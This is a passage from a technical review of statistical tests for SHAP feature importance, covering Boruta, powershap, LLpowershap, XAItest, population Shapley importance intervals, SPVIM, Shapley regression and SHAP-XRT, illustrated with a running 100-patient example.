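The R version of Boruta always adds at least five copies, so the first row cannot occur there. With many features, the test looks strict for each one, but it does not limit the chance of confirming at least one useless feature. If no feature is related to the outcome, the best real feature and the best copy have the same distribution of scores. The best real feature therefore beats the typical best copy in half of such studies, and with enough rounds Boruta confirms at least one useless feature in about half of them. A Bonferroni correction of the binomial p-values only increases the number of rounds this takes.

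The threshold can also fall during a run, because each rejected feature is removed along with its copy. A useless feature that is 2.2 standard errors from zero beats the best of 40 copies in about 32% of rounds, but the best of five copies in about 87%. If it stays undecided until most other features have been removed, it may be accepted.

The Python version of Boruta, boruta_py, lets the analyst compare features with a lower percentile of the shuffled copies' scores instead of the highest score. Its README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, says the highest score may be too strict a standard. At the 90th percentile, with many copies and rounds, about 10% of useless features would pass.

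### Powershap

*Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) replaces the full set of copies with a single noise column, so each run needs much less computation.

1. Add a column of random numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.
2. Train the model on a random 80% of the records and compute mean absolute SHAP on the other 20%.
3. Repeat $I$ times, with a new noise column and a new split each time.
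4. Average the noise column's scores over all runs. A feature's p-value is the proportion of runs in which this average exceeds the feature's own score.
5. Keep the features with a p-value below a threshold, by default 0.01.

Verhaeghe and colleagues omit the 1 usually added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value, and acknowledge that this makes their p-values too small. With ten runs, a feature passes the 0.01 threshold only if it beats the average noise score in every run, which gives it a p-value of zero. In the running example, ten runs would select $X_2$ in roughly 9% of studies. Hundreds of runs would reduce this to about 3%, still above the nominal 1%.

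Powershap's formula uses the variation in the scores of $X_2$ between runs, which is the wrong variation. It is too small because the training sets overlap, as in repeated cross-validation. The noise column is redrawn for each run, so its scores vary with the full sampling error. Madakkatel and Hyppönen describe powershap's p-value in reverse, as the position of the feature's average score among the noise scores, and that version would be closer to a real test. If $b_2=0.25$, the ordinary p-value is 0.012, powershap's published formula gives about 0.002, and the reversed one gives about 0.04.

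Powershap's automatic mode chooses the number of runs. It starts with ten and computes an effect size for each feature that passes,

$$d=\frac{\bar s_{\text{feature}}-\bar s_{\text{noise}}}{\tfrac12\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{feature}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores over runs. It then works out how many runs a t-test would need to detect that effect with 99% power at the 0.01 level, and adds runs, at most ten at a time, until it has enough. An effect size of 1 requires about 24 runs. The denominator is smaller than the usual pooled standard deviation by a factor of 1.4, so the formula asks for about half as many runs as the standard one would.

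Power here means the chance of separating a feature from noise in more runs on the same records. A study of 60 patients can reach 99% power in this sense within minutes and still have little chance of detecting a real biomarker.

### LLpowershap

Madakkatel and Hyppönen changed the score, the random features and the statistical test. They score each feature by its SHAP value for the logistic loss, which measures how far a predicted probability is from the true outcome. A feature scores well only if it brings predictions closer to the truth, so noise that the model memorized in training should score poorly on other records. Each run trains on 70% of the records, uses 10% to decide when to stop training, and computes SHAP values on the remaining 20%.

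Each run includes five noise columns, drawn from uniform, normal, exponential, logistic and Cauchy distributions, and records the highest score among them. Using a single noise column let more noise features through, up to 15 in one case where five columns let through none. A Mann–Whitney test compares each feature's scores with the highest noise scores across all runs. The method starts with 20 runs. Its power calculation uses the pooled standard deviation if the two sets of scores have similar variances, and the standard deviation of the feature's scores otherwise.

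Held-out records help less than they seem to, because a patient held out in one run is a training patient in most others. If $X_2$ correlates with the outcome by chance across all 100 patients, the correlation tends to appear in both the training and held-out parts of every split. In a squared-error version of the running example, including $X_2$ reduces the average held-out error across splits whenever $b_2$ is more than about 0.15 from zero, which happens in about 13% of studies. Fewer useless features would pass when the threshold is the highest of five noise scores, because that is stricter than zero.

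The Mann–Whitney test also treats the runs as independent observations. If a feature beats the highest noise score in 75% of all pairings, its one-sided p-value is about 0.003 with 20 runs and about $5\times10^{-10}$ with 100.

### Simulations with thousands of records

Madakkatel and Hyppönen compared the methods on simulated yes/no outcomes, following a design by Verhaeghe and colleagues. The datasets had 5000 or 10,000 records and 20, 100, 250 or 500 features, of which 3%, 10%, 33%, 50% or 90% were real predictors. They generated each combination with five random seeds and trained XGBoost models with 250 trees. The table shows how many real predictors each method found among 500 features with 5000 records.

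| Real predictors | BorutaShap | Powershap | LLpowershap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 | 34 | 50 | 50 |
| 165 | 67 | 154 | 157 |
| 250 | 66 | 214 | 201 |
| 450 | 63 | 260 | 244 |

BorutaShap lost most of its power when there were many real predictors. The attribution is divided among them, so each has a smaller score, but that score must still exceed the highest score among up to 500 copies. With 10,000 records, BorutaShap found 135 of the 450 real predictors, while powershap found 394 and LLpowershap found 374.

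The next table gives the average number of noise features selected with 5000 records, over all five proportions of real predictors.

| Total features | Average noise features present | BorutaShap | Powershap | LLpowershap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.16 | 1.88 | 0.04 |
| 250 | 157 | 0.04 | 2.44 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 314 | 0.04 | 3.92 | 0.88 |

BorutaShap selected about 1.3% of the noise features when there were 20 features in total and about 0.01% when there were 500. The rate fell with more features, as in the calculation above, but the rates were lower than calculated, perhaps because the trees often did not use noise features at all. Powershap selected between 1% and 3% at every size. Shapicant, which shuffles the outcome, selected 5.8 of about 13 noise features in the datasets with 20 features and 10,000 records.

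Verhaeghe and colleagues had obtained similar results in 2022 with CatBoost, another boosted-tree method. Their method, Powershap, found every real predictor in datasets of up to 250 features, 125 of them real, but only 38% of the 450 real predictors among 500 features. Removing the selected features and rerunning Powershap on the rest raised the share found to 73% without selecting any more noise features.

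These designs are favorable to all three methods. The real predictors are not copies or combinations of one another, the classes are easy to separate, and there are far more records than in most clinical studies. With 5000 records, chance correlations are about seven times smaller than with 100. A method that rarely selects noise here could select it often with 100 patients, especially if the real effects are so weak that the model fits noise instead.

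Results also depend on the model. Madelon is an artificial dataset with 500 features, 20 of them relevant. Kursa and Rudnicki's original Boruta confirmed exactly 20 features using all 2000 records. On a training set of 1950 records, BorutaShap kept 10 features with CatBoost and 6 with XGBoost. Powershap kept 22 with CatBoost, at least two of which must be irrelevant, and 10 with XGBoost.

### Comparisons from other groups

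*Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data* (2026) compared BorutaShap with GPU versions of Boruta, using 20 trials with different seeds. On a CT-scan dataset with 385 features, BorutaShap took 5 hours 20 minutes and kept 172 features. A model with those features had an $R^2$ of 0.902, compared with 0.907 for a model with all of them. On a news dataset, BorutaShap took over eight hours and kept five features, and the resulting model had an $R^2$ of −0.12. The paper omits BorutaShap from its classification test because the package supposedly cannot handle classification, but Verhaeghe and colleagues ran it on classification data, as did Madakkatel and Hyppönen.

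Speed and accuracy are poor measures of false findings. *ShadowVIMP* measured false findings directly, but for random-forest importance rather than SHAP. In a small simulated design, Boruta detected real predictors about as well as two other methods, but its type I error rate was twice as high. Correlated features and features with many categories also biased Boruta's results. ShadowVIMP, the method the paper introduces and one of the other two, compares each feature's score with the distribution of its own copies' scores. It also shuffles whole rows of the copied table, so the copies stay correlated with one another as the real features are.

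### Choosing a fair probe

A probe is a fair comparison only if the model would treat a useless real feature the same way. Trees favor continuous variables over yes/no ones, so a continuous probe tends to score higher than a useless yes/no feature, and a weak but real yes/no predictor may not outscore it. Conversely, an uninformative diagnosis code with many categories can outscore the probe.

LLpowershap's five distributions do not address this, because all five are continuous. Trees split on the order of values, so replacing a normal column with a Cauchy column makes almost no difference. The benefit probably comes from taking the highest of five scores, and five uniform columns might have worked equally well.

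Shuffled copies have the same values and categories as the real features, which is the main argument for using BorutaShap instead of a single noise column. The package loses part of this advantage by comparing every feature with the highest-scoring copy of any feature. This comparison has the same weakness as the maximum-statistic threshold when null scores differ in size. Comparing each feature with its own copies avoids this weakness but requires a correction for multiple testing.

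Copies also cause problems in small studies. With 60 features and 100 patients, adding a copy of each feature brings the total to 120 columns, too many for least squares to give a unique fit. Tree models still run, but they can split on the copies instead of the real predictors.

### XAItest

The R package XAItest adds a column called simThresh, built to relate to the outcome with a chosen p-value in a classical test (a t-test for two groups or a correlation test for a continuous outcome). The package trains a model on all the columns and uses the SHAP score of simThresh as the threshold for the other features. The method is fast because it needs only one model. According to the *XAItest* manual by Fievet and Hergalant, the default target p-value is 0.045 after a Bonferroni correction.

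A feature's classical p-value and its SHAP score measure different things, so the threshold does not correspond to any particular error rate. In the running example, suppose simThresh has a correlation p-value of exactly 0.05 with $Y$. The correlation test uses simThresh alone, but the regression also contains $X_1$, which explains half of the variance in $Y$. In that regression, the coefficient of simThresh averages about 0.14, or 1.4 standard errors from zero, and it varies from study to study. The useless $X_2$ would score higher than simThresh in about a quarter of studies.

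Fievet's tutorial for *XAItest* shows the same problem. One example has 50 samples in each of two groups, ten noise features and three real features. SHAP ranks all the noise features below simThresh and detects a real feature with a two-peaked distribution, which the t-test misses ($p=0.21$). After Fievet removes the two strongest features, the threshold rises from 0.00036 to 0.011, and a noise feature passes it with a score of 0.020. In a regression example with 100 samples, simThresh scores 0.030 and an irrelevant feature scores 0.092.

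The package's threshold function adds another risk because it takes the lowest SHAP score among all features with a significant classical p-value, not just simThresh. If two real predictors are nearly identical and the trees use only one, the other can score close to zero. The threshold then drops to that score, and almost every feature in the table passes.

*XAItest* (Fievet, Broséus and colleagues, 2025) compared simThresh with outcome shuffling and with mProbes, an older random-probe method. The comparison used four types of model and six simulated patterns that classical tests miss, including a difference in variance, concentric circles and a parabola. All the methods found simple patterns reliably, but most models did poorly on the complex ones. The paper recommends a single decision tree with simThresh and Gini importance, a score based on how well each split separates the groups, so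 its benchmark does not favor using the threshold with SHAP.

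## Confidence intervals for Shapley importance in the population

Shuffled outcomes and random probes show how high a useless feature would score in a trained model. Another group of methods treats importance as a property of the population and estimates it from a sample, with a confidence interval, much as a study would estimate average blood pressure.

The definition applies the SHAP formula to $\mu_0$, the true average outcome for patients with given features, instead of to the trained model. In the running example, $\mu_0(x)=x_1$, so the population's mean absolute SHAP is 0.80 for $X_1$ and zero for $X_2$, regardless of which 100 patients the analyst recruited. The fitted regression, with its $b_2=0.15$, is one way to estimate these two values, and a random forest trained on the same patients is another.

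$\mu_0$ is unknown, so errors in the trained model carry over into the estimated importance, and a valid interval has to account for them. The usual standard error also fails when the true importance is zero.

### Correcting the plug-in estimate

In a paper they revised in October 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues derive intervals for

$$\theta_p=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\phi_j(X;\mu_0)\bigr|^p .$$

With $p=1$ this is the population's mean absolute SHAP, and with $p=2$ it is the mean squared SHAP. They use marginal SHAP throughout.

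Importance can be estimated by averaging the $p$th power of an estimated SHAP curve, the function that gives each patient's SHAP value, over new patients, but errors in the curve bias the result. Suppose the true curve for $X_1$ is $x_1$, but the analyst's estimate is $1.2\,x_1$. With $p=2$, the average is $1.2^2=1.44$ instead of the true value of 1. Of the 0.44 error, 0.4 is twice the curve's error of 0.2. Statisticians call this a first-order bias because it is proportional to the error in the curve. Explaining more patients does not reduce it. The bias is negligible only if the curve's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which even a correctly specified regression does not achieve.

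Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections. For a pair of patients with features $X$ and $X'$, where the second has outcome $Y'$, the score is

$$|\hat\phi(X)|^p+\hat\gamma(X)\{\psi(X,X';\hat\mu)-\hat\phi(X)\}+\hat\alpha(X')\{Y'-\hat\mu(X')\}.$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the estimated SHAP curve, $\hat\mu$ is the outcome model, and $\psi$ is the SHAP value computed from $\hat\mu$ with the second patient as the only background record. The weight $\hat\gamma$ is the slope of $|u|^p$ at $u=\hat\phi(X)$, so for $p=2$ it is $2\hat\phi(X)$. The weight $\hat\alpha$ measures how much an error in the outcome model at $X'$ would change the importance.

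In the example, let the outcome model also be wrong, with a coefficient of 1.1 for $X_1$.

| Term | Error it addresses | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| First | None, because it is the plug-in estimate | 1.44 |
| Second | The estimated curve disagrees with the outcome model's own SHAP values | −0.24 |
| Third | The outcome model disagrees with the patients' actual outcomes | −0.24 |
| Sum | | 0.96 |

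The remaining error is −0.04, or −(0.2)². Errors in the curve now enter only after squaring, which makes small errors much smaller.

The final estimate averages the score over all pairs of patients, which is 4950 pairs for 100 patients. None of these patients may have contributed to training. The standard error of the estimate includes the noise in the outcomes, which enters through the third term. For $X_1$ with $p=1$ and 100 patients, treating the SHAP values as exact gives a standard error of 0.06. The large-sample formula of Whitehouse and colleagues gives about 0.12, and an interval of roughly 0.57 to 1.03.

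### Smoothing the absolute value

For $p=1$, the correction uses the slope of $|u|$, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If a patient's true SHAP value is close to zero, the estimate can easily have the wrong sign, and the correction then has the wrong sign too. Many features matter for some patients and not for others, so values at or near zero are common.

Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|u|$ with $|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$, which is smooth at zero and almost identical to $|u|$ away from zero. With $\beta=10$, a SHAP value of 0.5 stays at 0.50 and a value of 0.05 shrinks to 0.023. For $X_1$, this lowers the mean absolute SHAP value by only about 0.003.

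A larger $\beta$ reduces this distortion but makes the curve bend more sharply at zero, which magnifies the squared errors that remain after the correction. If the SHAP values spread evenly through zero, $\beta$ has to grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ but slower than $n^{1/2}$. With 100 patients these are 3.2 and 10, but they are growth rates and do not determine the value of $\beta$ for a particular study.

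### Assumptions and simulations

The theory requires a bounded outcome, which every yes/no outcome satisfies. It also requires the SHAP curve and the outcome model to be accurate enough. For $p=2$, the error in the curve must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. For $p=1$, with SHAP values spread evenly through zero, it must shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$ because $\beta$ grows.

The assumption about correlation is harder to meet in clinical data. Marginal SHAP evaluates the model at combinations of features that few real patients have, such as a 25-year-old with the kidney function of an 85-year-old. Few patients are available to check the model's errors there, so $\hat\alpha$ gives those patients extra weight. The weight is the ratio of how common a combination would be if two groups of features were independent to how common it really is. Ten features can be split into two groups in 511 ways,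 each with its own ratio. The theory requires these ratios to have finite variance, but for two normally distributed features the variance becomes infinite once the correlation reaches 0.5. Real laboratory values have a limited range, which keeps the variance finite, but a handful of patients can still dominate the estimate.

Whitehouse and colleagues' experiment measured only the error of the SHAP curve, and they did not simulate how often their intervals contain the true importance. They used five features, 500 to 20,000 records and six random seeds per setting. With the correction, and with all records used for both models, the mean squared error fell from 0.68 at 500 records to 0.14 at 20,000. Without the correction, and with half the records used for each model, it fell from 1.75 to 0.29. Because the two settings differ in both the correction and the share of records used for each model,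 this comparison does not isolate the correction's effect, although they report that the correction helped consistently.

The root mean squared error in these results shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.21}$, which is close to the rate required for $p=2$ but well short of the rate required for $p=1$. This estimate is rough because it comes from only six seeds, but the experiment does not support using the interval for mean absolute SHAP, even with thousands of records.

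### When the true importance is zero

A test of the population null needs an interval that is valid when the importance is exactly zero. For $X_2$, the true SHAP value is zero for every patient. The slope and both corrections are then zero too, so the patients' contributions have no variance. In a real study, the estimate and its standard error are both tiny, and their ratio does not follow a normal distribution even in large samples.

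The running example shows the effect with $p=2$, using 100 patients for training and another 100 for the interval. If $b_2=0.15$, the corrected score for $X_2$ averages −0.0225 over new patients, while the plug-in estimate is +0.0225. The two errors are the same size, but the negative estimate cannot be mistaken for a real effect. Across many such studies, the 95% interval excludes zero about 8% of the time. In most of these cases the whole interval lies below zero, even though a squared quantity cannot be negative.

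Whitehouse and colleagues propose replacing the estimated variance with a constant $c$ whenever the estimate is less than $c$. (The paper's formula uses a minimum, but the argument works only with a maximum.) When the importance is zero, its estimate approaches zero faster than the interval narrows, so in large samples the interval almost always contains zero. Rejecting the null when the interval excludes zero is therefore valid in large samples, with a type I error rate that falls below 5% and toward zero.

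The theory holds for any positive $c$, so it doesn't determine which value to use in a particular study. The floor also depends on the outcome's units. For mean absolute SHAP in mm Hg with 100 patients, a floor of 1 mm Hg on the standard deviation extends the interval at least 0.2 mm Hg on each side, and a floor of 10 mm Hg extends it at least 2 mm Hg. The first interval could be too narrow to cover the error left over from training, while the second would hide many real effects. Whitehouse and colleagues list tests of feature relevance as future work.

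### Dividing predictive performance

*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) applies Shapley's formula to performance instead of predictions. The value of a subset of features is the best performance any model could reach with those features alone, measured by $R^2$, AUC or accuracy. Williamson and Feng call a feature's share of this performance the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM).

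In the running example, $X_1$ explains half of the variance and $X_2$ explains none, so their SPVIM values for $R^2$ are 0.5 and 0. Adding a feature never lowers the best possible performance, so its contributions to different subsets are never negative and cannot cancel. A value of zero therefore means that the feature adds nothing to any subset.

Shapley values of this kind also credit a feature for information it shares with others. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, $X_2$ alone explains 32% of the variance. Its SPVIM is then 0.16, although its marginal SHAP value is zero. Testing whether $X_2$ adds anything to $X_1$ requires a conditional independence test.

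#### Sampling the subsets

An exact calculation would require a separate model for each subset of features, more than 130 billion models for 37 features. Williamson and Feng sample subsets instead:

1. Draw $m$ subsets at random, with a higher probability for very small and very large ones.
2. For each distinct subset, train a model on those features only, and measure its performance on patients held out of training.
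3. Fit a weighted regression that predicts a subset's performance from the features it contains. The coefficients are the SPVIM estimates. A constraint makes them add up to the difference between the full model and a model with no features.

The variance of an estimate is the sum of two parts, one from sampling patients and one from sampling subsets. More computation reduces only the second part. Williamson and Feng prove that the number of sampled subsets, $m$, needs to grow only in proportion to the number of patients, since the error from sampling patients remains however many subsets are sampled. Their packages, vimpy for Python and vimp for R, implement the method.

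#### Testing for zero importance

The vanishing variance causes more trouble here. If a feature is useless, the best models with and without it make identical predictions, so the part of the variance from sampling patients is zero. Only the part from sampling subsets is left, and the analyst can make that as small as they like by drawing more subsets. A test based on this variance would eventually reject the null hypothesis for a useless feature simply because the analyst drew enough subsets, much as BorutaShap does with extra rounds.

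Williamson and Feng therefore split the patients into two parts. They use the first to estimate the sum of the feature's importance and the performance of a model with no features, and the second to estimate that performance alone. The errors of the two estimates are independent, so the difference between the estimates still has some variance when the importance is zero. The null hypothesis is that the importance is at most $\delta$, the smallest amount the analyst cares about, and the test rejects it when the difference exceeds $\delta$ by enough standard errors.

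Splitting helps only if the performance of a model with no features (the base performance) varies from sample to sample. Base accuracy varies because the proportion of patients with the more common outcome does. But the base AUC is always 0.5 and the base $R^2$ is about zero, so with those measures the protection comes from choosing a $\delta$ above zero. The estimate for a useless feature then falls below $\delta$ by more and more standard errors as the study grows.

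#### Simulations and hospital deaths

Williamson and Feng simulated 1000 datasets at each of five sizes, from 500 to 4000 records. Each dataset had 200 features, of which three affected the outcome and four others were correlated with those three. They trained boosted trees and drew $2n$ feature subsets for a dataset of $n$ records. The 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely in the smaller datasets, but their coverage approached 95% as the size grew. The test had the intended type I error rate for the noise feature they examined. Power was close to 100% for the three real predictors and low for the correlated ones, whose true importance was at most 0.04. The real predictors were strong, since the features together explained about 77% of the variance, and few clinical models come close to that.

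They also analyzed 4000 intensive-care records with 37 features, using AUC to measure how well models predicted death in hospital. Summaries of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's level of consciousness, ranked first with both boosted trees and neural networks, but the confidence intervals were wide. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71 between the two models' SPVIM rankings and 0.37 between their mean absolute SHAP rankings. The models therefore ordered about 86% of feature pairs the same way by SPVIM and about 69% by SHAP. We would expect closer agreement under SPVIM if both models estimate the same population quantity, although agreement does not prove that either ranking is right.

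The analysis needed models for only 119 distinct subsets and took about two hours per model type. Drawing 4000 subsets with the published weights would give about 3000 distinct ones, so the analysis presumably drew fewer or favored the smallest and largest subsets more strongly than those weights do.

### Regressing outcomes on SHAP values

Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, uses a much simpler method called Shapley regression. The analyst trains a model on some of the patients, computes SHAP values for the others, and regresses the others' actual outcomes on those values:

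$$y_i=\phi_0+\sum_{k}\beta_k\,\phi_k(x_i)+\varepsilon_i .$$

A coefficient near 1 means the model learned the feature's effect at about the right size, while one near 0 means what it learned about the feature is noise. The test of the null hypothesis $\beta_k\le 0$ is one-sided because a SHAP value already includes the direction of the effect.

In the running example, the SHAP values of $X_2$ are $b_2$ times its distance from the mean, and $b_2$ comes from the training patients. The regression on the held-out patients therefore tests whether $X_2$ has an effect there in the direction that the training patients suggested. The size of $b_2$ cancels out, as it did in the t-test on patients' SHAP values, but this does no harm here because the held-out outcomes are new evidence. If $X_2$ is useless, the test rejects in 5% of studies, as it should.

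Joseph argues that a test against zero remains valid in large samples without holding patients out. This fails in the running example. When the same patients are used to fit the model and to run the test, the coefficient of $X_2$ is exactly 1 by construction, and the one-sided test rejects whenever $b_2$ is more than 1.645 standard errors from zero in either direction, which happens in 10% of studies. With a flexible model that memorizes its training outcomes, the test would reject even more often.

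A significant result is evidence that the effect this model learned for the feature helps to predict outcomes in new patients from the population. A non-significant result is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed a real effect. The regression adjusts for the other features only through their SHAP values, so if the model captured the effect of $X_1$ poorly, a correlated $X_2$ can look useful because it compensates for that error.

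For tests of whether a coefficient equals 1, and for the matching confidence intervals, the held-out set should contain at most $n_{\text{train}}^{2\xi}$ patients if the model's error shrinks as $n_{\text{train}}^{-\xi}$. Joseph estimated $\xi$ at 0.25 for random forests in one simulation, which allows only 10 held-out patients when 100 are used for training. To use every patient, the analyst rotates the held-out set through many folds and takes the median of the coefficients and of the interval limits. This doubles the error rate, so a 95% interval requires 97.5% intervals in the individual folds.

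Joseph's simulation had 10 to 10,000 records, three features and little noise. Joseph divided the model's predictions into six components, including interactions. The coefficients of the three real components approached 1 with more data, while the intervals for the three spurious ones mostly included zero. Each setting had only 25 repetitions, which is too few to check a 5% error rate, because a test that made no errors in 25 repetitions could still have a true error rate as high as 11%.

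The method described earlier, which regresses a model's predictions instead of the outcomes on its top SHAP features, does not estimate Shapley importance in the population. Its latest version reports intervals that allow for unequal variance. In tests with simulated outcomes on seven real sets of features, the 95% intervals contained their target 97–100% of the time on six sets and 75% of the time on the seventh. But the target was the best linear summary of one random forest's predictions, so the matching p-values only test whether the feature has a nonzero slope in that summary.

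### A bootstrap test of the whole SHAP curve

A kernel-based test from 2025, which Whitehouse and colleagues contrast with their own approach, addresses zero importance directly, with the null hypothesis that a feature's importance is zero for every patient. It was originally meant to find features that change how much a treatment helps, such as an antibody level that affects the benefit of a vaccine.

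The test estimates an importance curve, which can use Shapley weights, and smooths it by averaging over patients with similar features. It then measures the size of the whole smoothed curve. To find out how large the curve would be by chance, it bootstraps each patient's contribution, subtracts the original estimate, and then computes the size. Computing the size after resampling avoids the boundary problem that arises when bootstrapping mean absolute SHAP, as in the repair by Fang and Santos.

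In simulations with five or ten features and 250 to 2000 people, the test controlled its type I error rate but had low power in the smaller samples. Among 597 participants in a COVID-19 vaccine trial, two of the six characteristics examined, country and existing antibodies against the Omicron variant, changed the vaccine's effect on later antibody levels according to the Shapley measure.

The same mathematics covers ordinary prediction if the outcome replaces the estimated treatment benefit, but the simulations did not include that case. This version also uses conditional SHAP, so a useless feature can get credit through correlation. Whitehouse and colleagues object that the smoothed curve can be very different from the true SHAP curve. This affects the size of an effect more than the test, because with some kernels, including the commonly used Gaussian one, the smoothed curve is zero only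 if the original curve is zero.

### Using these methods with 100 patients

Of these methods, only Shapley regression has simulations with fewer than 250 records, and those had too few repetitions to measure error rates. Simple calculations can still show roughly what each method could detect in 100 patients.

In the running example, Shapley regression with 50 patients for training and 50 for testing detects a feature with a true coefficient of 0.3 about 67% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary test. With a 70/30 split, power falls to about 50%. These figures assume a correctly specified linear model, and a random forest trained on 50 patients would probably learn the effect less well. Joseph's limit for random forests would require 11 folds of about nine patients each, too few for a regression on ten features.

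The corrected interval for mean squared SHAP also requires training the model on separate patients. With a 50/50 split and no variance floor, the interval excludes zero for this feature in only about 20% of studies. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results would recover some of the lost power.

Suppose an analyst runs the SPVIM test with accuracy as the performance measure and 50 patients for each part of the test, and 40% of patients have the outcome. A model with no features is right 60% of the time, so all the features together can add at most 40 percentage points. With $\delta=0$, a single feature would need an estimated importance of at least 16 points to be significant. A weak or moderate biomarker would almost never reach that threshold, so a non-significant result is very little evidence that the biomarker doesn't matter.

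## Correlated features and conditional independence

The features in the running example are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree. Clinical measurements are rarely independent, and correlation makes the two versions disagree. Correlation can also result in a SHAP value of zero for an informative feature, or a nonzero value for a feature that has no relation to the outcome.

### An informative feature with a SHAP value of zero

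Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. The outcome is still $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$, and the model has learned this perfectly, so $f(x)=x_1$. To compute the SHAP values, we need the average prediction for each set of known features.

| Known features | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ only | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $X_2$ only | 0 | $0.8\,x_2$ |
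| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

The versions differ in the third row, because patients with the same $x_2$ have an average $X_1$ of $0.8\,x_2$.

Marginal SHAP therefore assigns $X_2$ a value of zero. Under conditional SHAP, $X_2$ adds $0.8\,x_2$ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is $0.4\,x_2$ and that of $X_1$ is $x_1-0.4\,x_2$. The mean absolute SHAP values for $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 0.80 and 0 in the marginal version, and 0.58 and 0.32 in the conditional version. If a patient has $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the prediction is average, but conditional SHAP assigns +0.4 to $X_2$ and −0.4 to $X_1$, even though the model ignores $X_2$.

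As in the SPVIM example, $X_2$ alone explains 32% of the variance of $Y$, so it is informative about $Y$ even though its marginal SHAP value is zero. It adds no information once $X_1$ is known, so its conditional SHAP value is not evidence against the null hypothesis of conditional independence.

The marginal score of zero for the useless feature $X_2$ also depends on a perfect model. With 100 patients and least squares, the correlation raises the standard error of $b_2$ from 0.10 to 0.17 and the average marginal score of $X_2$ from 0.064 to 0.106. A ridge regression would split the credit between the correlated features and give $X_2$ a coefficient of about 0.25, as in the earlier outcome-shuffling example.

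### Credit for a feature unrelated to the outcome

The amount of albumin in a urine sample rises with both kidney damage and the concentration of the urine, while the amount of creatinine mostly reflects the concentration. In a simplified model, let $D$ be kidney damage and $N$ the concentration of the urine, independent and each with variance 1. The albumin reading is $X_1=D+N$, the creatinine reading is $X_2=N$, and the outcome is $Y=D$.

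Creatinine on its own has no relation to the outcome here, so a t-test or a correlation would find nothing. Albumin alone explains half the variance. Together they explain all of it, because $X_1-X_2=D$. This is why doctors use the albumin-to-creatinine ratio. Statisticians call a feature like creatinine a suppressor, because it cancels noise in another feature.

The best model is $f(x)=x_1-x_2$. Marginal SHAP gives creatinine $-x_2$, with a mean absolute SHAP of 0.80, compared with 1.13 for albumin. Conditional SHAP gives creatinine $x_1/4-x_2/2$, with a mean absolute SHAP of 0.28, compared with 0.63 for albumin. Creatinine deserves credit for improving the predictions, and the conditional independence null is false for it. However, its negative effect in the model does not show that creatinine protects the kidneys. Screening features one at a time before training would have removed creatinine.

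### SHAP-XRT

*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects conditional SHAP to hypothesis tests. Each test is for one trained model, one patient, one feature $j$ and one subset $C$ of the other features. The null hypothesis is that when the features in $C$ are already fixed at the patient's values, also fixing feature $j$ at the patient's value does not change the distribution of the model's predictions.

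1. Keep the patient's values for $j$ and for the features in $C$. Draw the other features from their distribution given these values, and record the model's prediction $t$.
2. Keep only the features in $C$, draw all the others given these, and record the prediction. Repeat this $K$ times.
3. Count the predictions from step 2 that are at least as large as $t$, add 1, and divide by $K+1$. This is the p-value.

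The test is one-sided, so it detects features that raise the prediction. It does not use the outcomes, so it cannot show that a feature is related to the disease. It can also reject the null hypothesis for a feature that the model ignores. In the example with $f(x)=x_1$ and an empty $C$, the null is false for $X_2$ because conditioning on $X_2$ changes the distribution of $X_1$. For a patient with $x_2=2$, the average p-value is about 0.09.

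The analyst can replace each single prediction with an average over many draws. As the number of draws grows, the p-value falls to its minimum of $1/(K+1)$ for any feature that raises the average prediction, however slightly. A small p-value may therefore reflect only a large number of draws.

#### From contributions to p-values

Let $\gamma$ be the average amount that feature $j$ adds to the subset $C$, which is the bracket in Shapley's formula. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, two of them differ by at most 1, so the average difference cannot exceed the probability that the one with feature $j$ is larger. With a single draw per prediction and a large $K$, this gives

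$$\mathbb{E}[p]\le 1-\gamma .$$

An analyst can therefore expect to reject the null at the 0.05 level if $\gamma$ is above 0.95. For negative contributions, Teneggi and colleagues prove that the expected p-value is at least $\gamma^2$, so there is no reason to expect a rejection when $\gamma$ is below about −0.22. Swapping the two predictions in the argument above gives the tighter bound $|\gamma|$, which moves that limit to −0.05. No conclusion follows when $\gamma$ is between −0.05 and 0.95.

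A SHAP value averages a feature's contributions over all subsets and corresponds to the global null hypothesis that feature $j$ makes no difference to any subset. Twice the average of the p-values for the individual subsets, with Shapley's weights, is a valid p-value for this hypothesis, and its expected value is at most $2(1-\phi_j)$. Rejection at the 0.05 level is therefore expected only if the SHAP value is at least 0.975. If the SHAP value is below 0.5, the bound is above 1 and is uninformative. Few features in clinical risk models come close to 0.975. For example, the leading feature in the breast-cancer classifier of Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.26 on the probability scale.

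Rejecting the global null shows only that the feature matters for at least one subset. We can conclude from the SHAP value that the feature matters for every subset only if the value is even closer to 1 (above 0.9992 for ten features).

Teneggi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a neural network that detects malaria-infected cells in images of blood smears. They divided each image into four quadrants and treated each as a feature. When one quadrant held the only infected cell, its SHAP value was about 1 and all eight of its tests had p-values near zero. When two quadrants held infected cells, each had a SHAP value of about 0.5. Either quadrant was enough for a positive prediction, so each mattered only when the other was hidden. Half of the tests rejected, which shows that the global null was false, but the bound of $2(1-0.5)=1$ was too large to reject it. Two redundant laboratory tests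 would split credit in the same way.

### MinShap

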